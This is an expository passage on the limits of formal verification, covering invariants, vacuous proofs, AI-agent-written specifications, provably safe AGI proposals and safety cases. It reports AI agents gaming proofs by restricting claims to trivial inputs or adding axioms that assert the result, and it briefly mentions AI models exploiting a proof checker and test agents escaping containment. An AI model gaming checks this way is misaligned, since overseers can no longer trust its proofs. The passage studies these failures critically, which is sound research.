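3. The safety controller works out whether the car could pass the obstacle within one cycle at full acceleration. If so, it brakes hard. If not, it passes on the request.
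4. The car moves for at most one cycle.

The specification is that the car never passes the obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, a proof checker for systems that combine digital control with continuous motion. The invariant is the specification itself, and every cycle preserves it. If the safety controller forwards the request, the car can't reach beyond the obstacle in that cycle. If the controller brakes, the assumption in the first action ensures that the car has enough room to stop.

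But the controller is unsafe. Suppose a cycle lasts one second, the car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the assumption about stopping uses a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared. The car is standing still, one metre from an obstacle.

1. The nominal controller requests an acceleration of 1.8.
2. At full acceleration the car would travel ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 metre in the cycle. This would not take it past the obstacle, so the safety controller passes on the request.
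3. After one second the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second.
4. To stop at a braking rate of 3, it needs 1.8² / (2 × 3) = 0.54 metres. It has 0.1 metres left.

To stop in time, the car would have to brake at more than 16 metres per second squared. An ordinary car cannot brake that hard, so it hits the obstacle if the obstacle stays where it is.

This crash does not happen in the model. At the start of the next cycle, the environment sets the obstacle's position again, and the model includes the assumption that the car has room to stop. The obstacle must therefore be at least 0.54 metres ahead, which excludes every run in which it stays where it was. The theorem is true of the remaining runs, in which the obstacle jumps farther ahead each time the car gets too close.

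The same mistake is easy to make with the water tank. Suppose an engineer assumes that the tank has room for 5 more litres at the start of every step. She can then prove that a pump which adds 5 litres at every step never overflows the tank, even though nothing removes any water. She should have assumed this only for the start of the first step, because the controller has to keep enough room after that.

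Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, in every state that satisfies the invariant, the surroundings be allowed to leave the obstacle where it is. The original invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, fails this requirement in the state after the first second. A stronger invariant, that the car still has room to stop, meets the requirement, but the unsafe controller does not preserve that invariant, so the proof now fails.

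They also repaired the controller so that it passes on a request only if there is room both for one cycle at full acceleration and for braking afterwards. In the example this takes 1 + 2² / (2 × 3), or about 1.67 metres. The car has only 1 metre, so the safety controller brakes and the car stays put. Similarly, the tank's controller stops the pump above 95 litres to leave room for what the next step might add.

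Selvaraj and colleagues point out that a monitor that brakes the car as soon as reality departs from the model while driving would act too late here. The assumption fails only once the car is already too close, after the controller has made its mistake.

### Vacuous proofs

An implication "if A, then B" is *vacuously* true when A is never true. A safety theorem is vacuous when no run satisfies its assumptions, as in this example:

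1. Assume that the pump adds at least 5 litres at every step.
2. Assume that the pump adds at most 3 litres at every step.
3. Then the tank never overflows.

No run satisfies both assumptions, so no run can be a counterexample, and a checker correctly accepts the proof. The engineer who forgot to delete r = L from her theorem had the same problem. Two engineers might put these two lines in different files after reading the data sheets of different pumps, though nobody would write them next to each other.

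An engineer can check the assumptions for contradictions by looking for a run that meets all of them, or by trying to prove something absurd from them, such as "the tank overflows at every step". If the checker accepts the proof, the assumptions contradict each other.

Neither check catches assumptions that are consistent but too strong. In another of their models, Selvaraj and colleagues assume that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. Many runs satisfy this assumption, so it is consistent. But the obstacle is always at least a braking distance away, so the car can't pass it in a single cycle whatever the safety controller does. The theorem is true, but proving it doesn't show that the safety controller works.

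They suggest deleting the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the controller. An engineer can test the tank proof the same way by replacing the controller with one that always runs the pump. With the original assumptions, the proof then fails, as it should, because the pump can add 5 litres to a tank that already holds 97.

Selvaraj and colleagues also applied their two conditions to an existing proof about the European Train Control System, which limits how far and how fast trains may go, and the proof met both. One sound example is not enough to estimate how often published proofs fail the conditions, but it shows that people can run such checks on a model somebody else wrote.

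### Specifications written by AI agents

When an AI agent writes both the specification and the proof, it can succeed by choosing a specification that is easy to prove. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did this in K, a framework in which people define a programming language by rules for how each instruction changes the machine's state, then prove claims about programs in that language.

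One of their programs adds up the numbers from N down to 1 in a loop. Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes proved their claims only for N ≤ 0, where the loop never runs and the proof is trivial. K accepted the proofs because the claims were true. A separate check rejected them because every specification had to cover a list of inputs, some of which were positive.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether expert advice would help. They gave agents 31 small programs in a language where familiar symbols had new meanings, so that a minus sign might stand for addition. Some agents got only the rules for an acceptable answer, some also got general advice about planning, and others got procedures that experts had written after studying failed proofs. Luna gave 19 acceptable answers out of 31 with the experts' procedures and 15 in each of the other groups. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave 16 with the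 procedures, 17 with the rules alone and 18 with general advice. Differences this small could be due to chance. The procedures also did not prevent the original problem, since an agent that was given them still restricted another program's claim to N ≤ 0.

Checking a specification against a list of required inputs catches one that covers too few cases, but not one that makes the wrong claim about them. To catch wrong claims, Zhai and colleagues used a second AI to audit the whole package. The auditor checks whether the claim matches the task and whether the agent has justified any rules it added. In K, a rule acts as an axiom, so an agent could add a rule stating that the program returns the right answer, and the proof would then succeed whatever the program did.

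The test of the auditor used 12 pairs of packages, each pairing a sound version with one that had a planted defect. All 24 packages passed K's proof check. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. One defect was a rule that skipped an incorrect piece of the program and supplied the specified result instead.

This is encouraging, but 12 is a small sample. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 76% to 100%, so the auditor could miss nearly a quarter of such defects. The researchers also planted the defects themselves, and errors that an agent makes by accident may be harder to spot.

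The same caution applies to their largest result. They had agents write programs, specifications and proofs for the 164 tasks of HumanEval, a collection of Python exercises. After two repairs, every task passed an AI audit. However, the experts had developed their procedures on the same tasks, so the result does not show how well agents would do on new ones. Passing an AI audit is also weaker evidence than a specification written by someone independent. If similar models write and audit the specification, they may misread the task in the same way.

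One of the two repairs corrected a small error in the specification for splitting a text into words at its spaces. Python treats 29 characters as whitespace, but the specification recognised only 4 of them, so a program could satisfy it and still fail to split some texts. An earlier mistake was in the rules describing Python itself, which gave the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, while Python gives −2. A proof about remainders could therefore have been valid under those rules but wrong about Python.

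### The errors by place

The table sorts these cases by the four places where an error can leave a proved system unsafe: the checker, the theory, the specification and the model. It also includes the kernel faults of 2026 for comparison, because none of the other cases involved a faulty checker.

| Case | What was wrong | Place |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Unproved parts of the compiler produced wrong code | Model, which takes these parts to be correct |
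| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | Verified parts relied on false assumptions | Model; MIT's notes also mention specifications and the use of tools |
| lean-zip's archive reader (Gopinathan) | Nobody had stated what it must do with a false file size | Specification |
| Lean's runtime (Gopinathan) | It reserved too little memory for a huge request | Model |
| Tank alarm (Dantas and colleagues) | The proof used 32-bit integers and the board uses 16-bit ones | Model |
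| Driving controller (Selvaraj and colleagues) | The obstacle always moved out of the way | Model |
| Sum of N numbers (Zhai and colleagues) | The claim covered only N ≤ 0 | Specification |
| Splitting text (Zhai and colleagues) | The definition recognised 4 of 29 whitespace characters | Specification |
| Planted rule (Zhai and colleagues) | An added rule asserted the result | Theory |
| Python remainders (Zhai and colleagues) | The rules disagreed with Python | Model |
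| Lean's kernel | It accepted proofs of False | Checker |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, we could put lean-zip's archive reader under the model instead, because the proofs assume that the archive has already been read correctly. The choice suggests different repairs, since someone has to write and prove another theorem if the specification is incomplete, but change the machine or the model if an assumption of the model is false.

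More rows in the table describe errors in the model than errors anywhere else, as Fetzer's argument about running machines would lead us to expect. But the table doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs in practice. Dantas et al. and Selvaraj et al. built their examples to illustrate problems with models, and researchers planted the false rule. The testers also looked where their tools work best. A fuzzer is good at finding crashes where a program reads files, but it can't detect that a specification omits something users want.

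### The missing comparisons

When testers find no errors in proved code, the result is less impressive than it sounds. If a program has a valid proof in a sound theory, and the model is right, it cannot violate its specification. So whenever someone observes a violation, we blame the model, the theory or the checker. If the program does harm without violating its specification, we blame the specification. The proved code is therefore, almost by definition, never at fault. A better measure of verification is how often the whole system fails its users, including through the parts without a proof.

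To judge how much proofs reduce errors, we need to know how often similar systems fail without them. Yang and colleagues come closest to showing this, since they ran the same tests on CompCert and its competitors. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, but this number means little without a count from unverified systems of similar size, studied as carefully. Gopinathan did not report running the same 105 million tests on the original zlib, which would have tested the benefit of using verified Lean code instead of C, or on a Lean version without theorems, which would have separated the benefit of the proofs from that of the language.

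A fairer experiment would give two teams the same requirements and budget. One team would spend part of its budget on proofs, while the other would spend that part on more testing and code review. Independent testers who did not know which system had the proofs would then attack both and count the failures that users would notice. The verified system might have more of these failures if its team had to neglect the archive reader to prove the decompressor correct.

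## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers want proofs of safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. This is much harder than proving the safety of compilers, kernels and industrial controllers, which each do a fairly fixed job. The boldest researchers regard proof as the only way to control AGI. Others ask for a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, that follows from stated assumptions. Both proposals depend on how well people can describe the world in mathematics, and most criticism has focused on that.

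### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only way to build AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They say that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, and did not mean "proof" in the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

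Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware, so that a graphics processor, a drone or a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would face a separate check at every stage. AI would help people write the specifications and would write the programs and proofs itself, but it would not write the proof checker.

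They expect that most of the final programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn the task, and other tools would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code. For example, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to do binary addition, used an automated method to turn the learned algorithm into Python, and proved in the verification language Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This shows that the steps can work on a small scale, but addition has an exact definition that the program can be checked against, and nobody has such a definition of harmless advice.

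Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that *only* proof will do starts from Gödel's completeness theorem:

1. Any sentence that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms has a derivation.
2. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

Step 3 is correct if the axioms determine everything the machine can do, because every safe finite machine then has a proof of its safety. But that proof may be far too long to write down, so failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw.

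If the axioms describe a physical system only in part, the lack of a safety proof does not imply that an AI could exploit the system. Suppose an engineer has not inspected a tank's level sensor and assumes nothing about it. She cannot prove that the tank never overflows, because her assumptions are also true of a tank with a bad sensor. The completeness theorem implies only that the tank overflows in some structure that satisfies her assumptions. Her own sensor may be perfect, in which case an AI has nothing to exploit.

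Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that people can trust proofs more than evidence. They accept that a system could be safe without anyone writing out the proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI could fake. It could not prove a false theorem. This is a good reason to want proofs, but the premises of a proof about the real world also rest on evidence. An AI that can fake a safety record can also fake the report of a sensor's last inspection. It might also find a fault in the proof checker, as AI models did with Lean's kernel in 2026. Even so, a proof leaves people with fewer things to guard, which helps a lot against a clever adversary.

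### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, makes a more careful proposal. It defines an AI system as *guaranteed safe* if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* supplies a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

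Suppose an AI controls the tank's pump and asks to add some amount of water. The world model gives every level that could result, and the verifier looks for a proof that none is above 100 litres. The pump runs only if the verifier finds one. As with the controller that limits an untrusted computer's requests, nobody needs to understand how the AI chose the amount. The world model is necessary because a request for 5 litres is harmless when the tank is half empty but dangerous when it holds 97.

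The specification can fail even if the other two parts are good. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people often replace a vague idea such as harm with something easier to measure, and that a capable system optimising for the measure can do well on it without achieving what people intended. For example, an AI that has to keep the sensor's *reading* below 100 could succeed by damaging the sensor.

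The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose a tank starts with 10 litres, and a faulty pump adds or removes 1 litre at each step with equal probability. The pump stops for good if the tank is empty or reaches 100 litres, and reaching 100 litres is the bad event. Let V be the level in litres divided by 100.

1. At the start, V is 0.1.
2. Each step is as likely to raise V by 0.01 as to lower it by 0.01, and V stays the same once the pump has stopped. The average of V over all possible runs is therefore always 0.1.
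3. V is never negative, and it is 1 in every run that has reached 100 litres. If more than 10% of runs had reached 100 litres, the average would be above 0.1.
4. So the probability that the tank ever reaches 100 litres is at most 10%.

As with an invariant, a checker only has to examine single steps to verify the formula for V. For complicated systems, AI can search for such a formula. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann hopes to use *neural certificates*, where a network learns the formula and a small, trusted checker confirms that it has the required properties.

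The 10% figure depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the pump actually adds water with probability 0.51 and removes it with probability 0.49, the chance of reaching 100 litres is about 34%, so an error of one percentage point in the model more than triples the risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including such errors in the final figure. Suppose that at each of n steps, the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. A system that provably meets its specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this lower bound is 92% for a day, 55% for a week and 7% for thirty days. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. But someone has to estimate ε from experience, which is a poor guide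 if the AI seeks out situations that the model gets wrong.

They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, with a backup that takes over if the world model looks inaccurate. This is sensible, but a monitor may detect the error too late, as with the unsafe car controller that had a proof. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. This would help most if people used each renewal to compare the world model with what had happened.

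The definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows even weaker guarantees. A verifier may estimate the risk by a method that would become accurate if it ran forever, which is little help to someone who has to decide now. They say a strong guarantee needs more, such as a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

A certificate for an AI system would therefore mean that the system meets a given specification, with at least a given probability, in every situation the world model allows, but not that the real situation is one of these. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If possible, it should allow for more than can really happen, as the tank's engineer did when she assumed that the sensor might read up to 4 litres low. But, as with any proof about a model, the verifier cannot check whether the model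 meets this requirement. So proof alone cannot show that a system is guaranteed safe by their definition, even when it is.

### An earlier warning from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the work on tiling agents, warned in 2013 against reading too much into the word "provable". MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* uses encryption as its example. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was at least as hard as factoring a large number. People called the system "provably secure", though nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that attackers could break the system much more easily if they tricked a user into decrypting a message they had chosen. Attackers can also learn secrets from the power a computer uses, which security proofs usually leave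 out. In 2009 cryptographers broke a "provably secure" signature scheme whose four-page proof contained an unnoticed error. A proof checker would have caught that error, but none of the other problems.

MIRI concluded that we can never be certain that a specification covers everything we care about, or that a complex proof has no mistakes. Proofs still give more confidence than we could otherwise have. This is a better summary of what proof can do than Tegmark and Omohundro's. MIRI went too far, though, when it said of advanced AI, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." An unproved system may be unsafe, and running it may be foolish, but it may still turn out to be safe.

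MIRI also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on one advantage of proof. If the theory is consistent and the checker is sound, a derivation of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten from the same premises, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. The bound (1 − ε)^n, by contrast, can fall a great deal over a long period of use, because the chance that the world model goes wrong can grow with every step the system takes.

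### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics of these proposals object that biology and the social sciences have no complete set of formal rules. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that checks, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Such an AI would need a model of how molecules cause disease. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an artificially small set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and some infections take years to do their damage.

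The objection succeeds against a certificate that an arbitrary sequence is harmless, but not against a more modest machine that Dalrymple and colleagues also mention, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The certificate would cover only the listed sequences, and others could still be dangerous. Biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list, and no proof could establish whether it was complete.

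Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model allow a whole set of human behaviours rather than predict what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. The tank's proof would still hold if an operator could draw off water whenever she liked. But if she could also pour in a bucket of water at any time, the tank would not be safe and no proof would exist. This method does not rely on predictions that nobody can make, but it can make useful guarantees impossible. For example, a chatbot could say almost nothing if it had to be harmless whatever its users did with its answers.

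Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate enough for one plan to succeed, while the defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and stating the assumptions is useful because outsiders can then challenge them, but it does not make them any more likely to be true.

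### Known physics and unknown starting conditions

Another reply to the critics is that we already know the basic laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues say there is good reason to believe that our best physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification could require a system to stay within those domains. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier concern of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems a minor worry, because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one. Water tanks designed with Newton's mechanics still worked after Einstein's theory replaced it.

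Deriving a conclusion about a tank or a person from the basic rules is harder. Sometimes it takes only a line. If the tank is empty and its only supply holds 90 litres, it cannot overflow whatever the controller does, because the pump cannot create water. Such an argument doesn't require simulating the flow, and engineers could often make one apply, for example by fitting a smaller supply. But no known conservation law rules out that a new molecule is poisonous, and deriving its toxicity from particle physics is far beyond any computer.

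Such a derivation would also need data about the starting conditions. In 2024 researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. They want to infer those facts from data and allow cautiously for what remains uncertain.

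A proof does not always need exact data. The tank's proof holds for any starting level from 0 to 100 litres, so nobody has to measure the level precisely. A proof about a drug would similarly have to cover every patient who might take it, including one with a rare allergy that no doctor has seen. If the model includes this patient, the proof may fail, and if the model leaves her out, the certificate does not apply to her. The critics are therefore right about harm to bodies and minds, where small differences can matter a lot. They are much less convincing about locks, pumps and computer chips, which people build to behave the same way in a wide range of conditions.

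### Designing for proof and letting AI write it

Critics also ask why we don't already have such proofs if they are practical. A proof that a drone can never hurt anyone would be very valuable, yet no drone comes with one. Supporters answer that people have had to write proofs by hand, at great expense, for systems that nobody designed with proof in mind, and that both of these things can change.

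The point about design is a good answer to the undecidability of containment, since engineers only have to verify the programs they choose to build, but it works only for the parts they design. The maker of a tank can choose a simple controller and a sensor that is easy to inspect, but she can't choose the weather. An AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts deals mostly with things that nobody designed to be verified.

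Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to write proofs soon, and that prediction has held up well. In 2023 they acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the scale they needed. By 2026 Claude models had written con-leche, the verified kernel for Lean, along with its proof. The lack of earlier examples is therefore weaker evidence against their proposal than it was, at least for software.

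They were less confident about replacing neural networks with verified code. An AI might be able to write out its own knowledge as a program, but they worried that only an AGI could do this, and some researchers think that would be too late. They had more hope for tools that study a network from outside. Binary addition is much simpler than what a language model does, and writing proofs faster does not close that gap, because a proof first needs code and a specification.

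A proof-writing AI also cannot determine whether the premises are true. Ammann uses this point to argue for better tools for human reviewers. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and the assumptions around them become the main things people have to trust. An AI could help by suggesting cases that a specification misses, but people would still have to judge whether those cases matter.

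A buyer also needs reason to think the proof is about the machine she bought. Ammann lists this as an open problem. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell from a certificate whether it describes the program they are using. Tegmark and Omohundro would use hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. They would like a proof that it detects every physically possible attack, which would require a model of every way to interfere with a chip. More modest hardware could still be valuable, but inspectors would have to check it, as they do other safety equipment.

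### What the programmes have proved so far

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient instead.

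The programme also stopped a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing models and specifications, storing proofs and checking them quickly. The decision was probably sensible, because general-purpose models were writing proofs well a year later. Their success also supports the view that proof-writing is no longer the main obstacle.

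ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. Projects from the first round continue, including one on supply chains for medicines, whose team has built a library of mathematical models and interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. This is useful groundwork for a world model but does not yet prove that an AI manages a supply chain safely.

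In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which would protect connections that power grids and water systems now make over the open internet. In 2026, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Paying for attacks is a good idea, since most of the faults that testers have found in verified systems were outside the proved code.

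A proof about a firewall would be about ordinary software, even if AI wrote every line. The theorems about con-leche and lean-zip likewise do not cover how the AI that wrote each program will behave. These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's hopes for secure infrastructure much more than their claim about controlling AGI.

Containing an AI also takes more than proving each component correct. A proof ruling out the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 would have had to model every route out of the test environment. Kang and Kim point out that it would also have had to model everything the deployed services could do, including things their designers never intended. Nobody had such a proof, so the escape is not evidence of how well containment proofs work.

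## Proof as one kind of evidence in a safety case

Regulators who license aircraft and nuclear reactors have to judge whole systems, and most parts of those systems have no formal proof. In many industries the developer gives them a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof can be part of the evidence, along with test results, inspection reports and expert opinion. (Engineers speak of an *assurance case* when the argument may concern another property, such as security.)

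### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the real system and breaks it into smaller claims until each has evidence of its own. Take the repaired water tank, whose controller stops the pump at any reading above 91 litres. The top claim might be that this tank, on this roof, will not overflow in its first ten years. It follows from five smaller claims:

1. If claims 2 to 5 are true, the level never exceeds 100 litres.
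2. For ten years, the sensor reads at most 4 litres low.
3. The pump delivers at most 5 litres in a step, and nothing when the controller stops it.
4. The installed controller follows its rule.
5. The tank holds 100 litres, starts with no more than that, and gets water only from the pump.

The derivation for the tank supports only claim 1. A proof about the program's code could help with claim 4, but the rest requires physical measurement, a pump test and an inspection on the roof.

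The main alternative to a safety case is a standard that lists the tests a developer must run and the documents it must produce. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, regards a standard as a generic safety case whose argument nobody wrote down. The committee that wrote the standard presumably discussed why each test was necessary, but it published only the list. An explicit safety case can fit an unusual system better, but it depends more on its reviewers. One practitioner told Rushby he feared that regulators without a strong safety culture would probe a few minor details and then accept almost anything.

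### What a machine can check

*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a safety case. *Logic doubt* concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and *epistemic doubt* concerns whether people's knowledge of the system and its surroundings is accurate and complete. A proof checker can remove most logic doubt, but addressing epistemic doubt requires human experience and insight. Rushby illustrates the difference with a computer-checked proof of the existence of God, based on the ontological argument. The proof is formally correct, but most readers will still want to examine its premises.

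He had earlier tried this on the top level of an example safety case by Michael Holloway, translating it into the language of PVS, a verification system. The main axiom is that a system is safe if the safety claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard. Another is that if the hazard analysis document is good, then the system has exactly three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. PVS cannot determine whether a document is good, so the reviewers read it and, if satisfied, add "this document is good" as a further axiom. PVS then checks the whole argument in seconds and lists the judgements on which the conclusion depends.

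This is useful bookkeeping for a large case. If a reviewer later withdraws her approval of the hazard analysis, PVS can show at once which conclusions no longer follow. But the check would also succeed if the reviewers had approved a blank document. Rushby concedes that he does not know whether faulty logic is a threat in real safety cases, although other researchers had found flawed reasoning in small examples. If most bad cases fail because of false premises, checking the logic will not prevent many accidents.

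Rushby suggests reducing epistemic doubt by making the premises as weak as the argument allows. A simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in every circumstance, while the safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance. One distance is easier to check on a test track than a page of equations. The tank's claim 2 is a premise of this kind, since it puts a bound on the sensor's error without describing how the sensor works.

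### The probability that software is perfect

Claims about whole systems usually involve probabilities. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains the origin of a well-known figure in aviation, a probability of about one in a billion per hour for each possible catastrophic failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and the fleet should expect to suffer none of them, each failure must be about that unlikely.

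Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion, the aviation figure for catastrophic failures. Random tests that match real use can support a failure probability down to about one in 10,000, but according to one calculation Rushby cites, reaching one in a billion could take 114,000 years. Standards for aircraft software therefore require evidence that the software is correct. The standard he discusses has 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous, where the corresponding failure rate is roughly one in 10 million, and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic, where it is roughly one in a billion. It is hard to see how one extra objective, a stricter kind of test coverage, could make software a hundred times more reliable.

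Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability, proposed around 2000 that such evidence supports a different claim, that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it never has a safety-relevant failure, however long it runs. A program can satisfy its specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. An assessor will rarely be certain that software is perfect, but she can estimate the probability that it is. One way to interpret this probability is as the share of perfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job by the same methods.

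A probability of perfection is more useful than a failure rate when a system has a long life. Suppose the tank's controller has to stop the pump 100,000 times. If it fails once in 10,000 times on average, it will almost certainly fail at some point. But if the assessor thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the software is *imperfect*, then her probability that it ever fails is at most one in 10,000, because perfect software never fails.

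### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

Many critical systems have two *channels*, either of which can make the system safe. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities to estimate how often both fail can be badly misleading, as with two proof checkers, because some occasions are harder than others. Suppose two controllers fail to stop the pump only on the hardest 1% of occasions, and on those each fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each fails once in 1,000 times overall, but both fail together once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times more often than the one in a million that multiplying gives.

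*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed that the probabilities for two channels can be multiplied if one of them is the probability that its channel is imperfect. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The plant's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

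For the tank, let channel A be an elaborate controller that fails to stop the pump with probability p_A on a randomly chosen occasion. Let channel B be a simple, verified cut-off that is imperfect with probability p_B.

1. The tank overflows only if A and B both fail on the same occasion.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of an overflow is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
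3. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every occasion. If we already know p_A, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail this time.
4. We can therefore multiply, and the probability of an overflow is at most p_A × p_B.

The second step is very cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This assumption removes the problem of hard occasions.

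In practice assessors do not know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and then B is suspect too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that with such a fault the system always fails. Writing P_A and P_B for the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault, the bound becomes

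C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

Their example uses C = 1/100,000, P_A = 1/1,000 and P_B = 1/100. The product P_A × P_B is also 1/100,000, so the bound is about 2 in 100,000.

This holds only if the tests of A match real use, the two channels share very little equipment, and C is large enough to allow for every connection between the assessors' beliefs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept the multiplication for known probabilities in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but state that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent.

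The example also shows that a better proof may do little to lower the bound. If more verification cut P_B from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the bound would fall by only about half, because C would not change. British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for a whole system, arguing that some doubt about the requirements always remains.

An incident in February 2005 shows the kind of fault C has to cover. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks had plenty. The computer that controlled fuel transfer between tanks gave the right commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both faults to the same mistaken idea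 about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in the requirements.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found that an assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts" without assuming that her beliefs about p_A and p_B are independent. If she is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, she can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million times. But the remaining 15% of her belief places no limit on the failure rate, so her overall estimate of the probability of failure may be far higher than one in 100 million.

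### Where the number comes from

A derivation does not include a probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby also don't replace "is perfect" with "has a valid proof" in their argument, because the specification may be wrong, in which case step 2 would no longer hold.

An assessor has to estimate the probability that something is wrong with the proof. Rushby suggests about one in 10,000 for errors in the formal statements, about the same for omissions from the analysis, and one in 100,000 or less for a faulty proof checker. He bases the ranking on his own experience. The figures add up to about 2.1 in 10,000, roughly twice his target of one in 10,000, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

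Rushby also excludes wrong requirements from the calculation because they belong to the rest of the safety case, though he writes that they seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. The two-channel formula includes them in C, so justifying a value of one in 100,000 for C takes a great deal of evidence.

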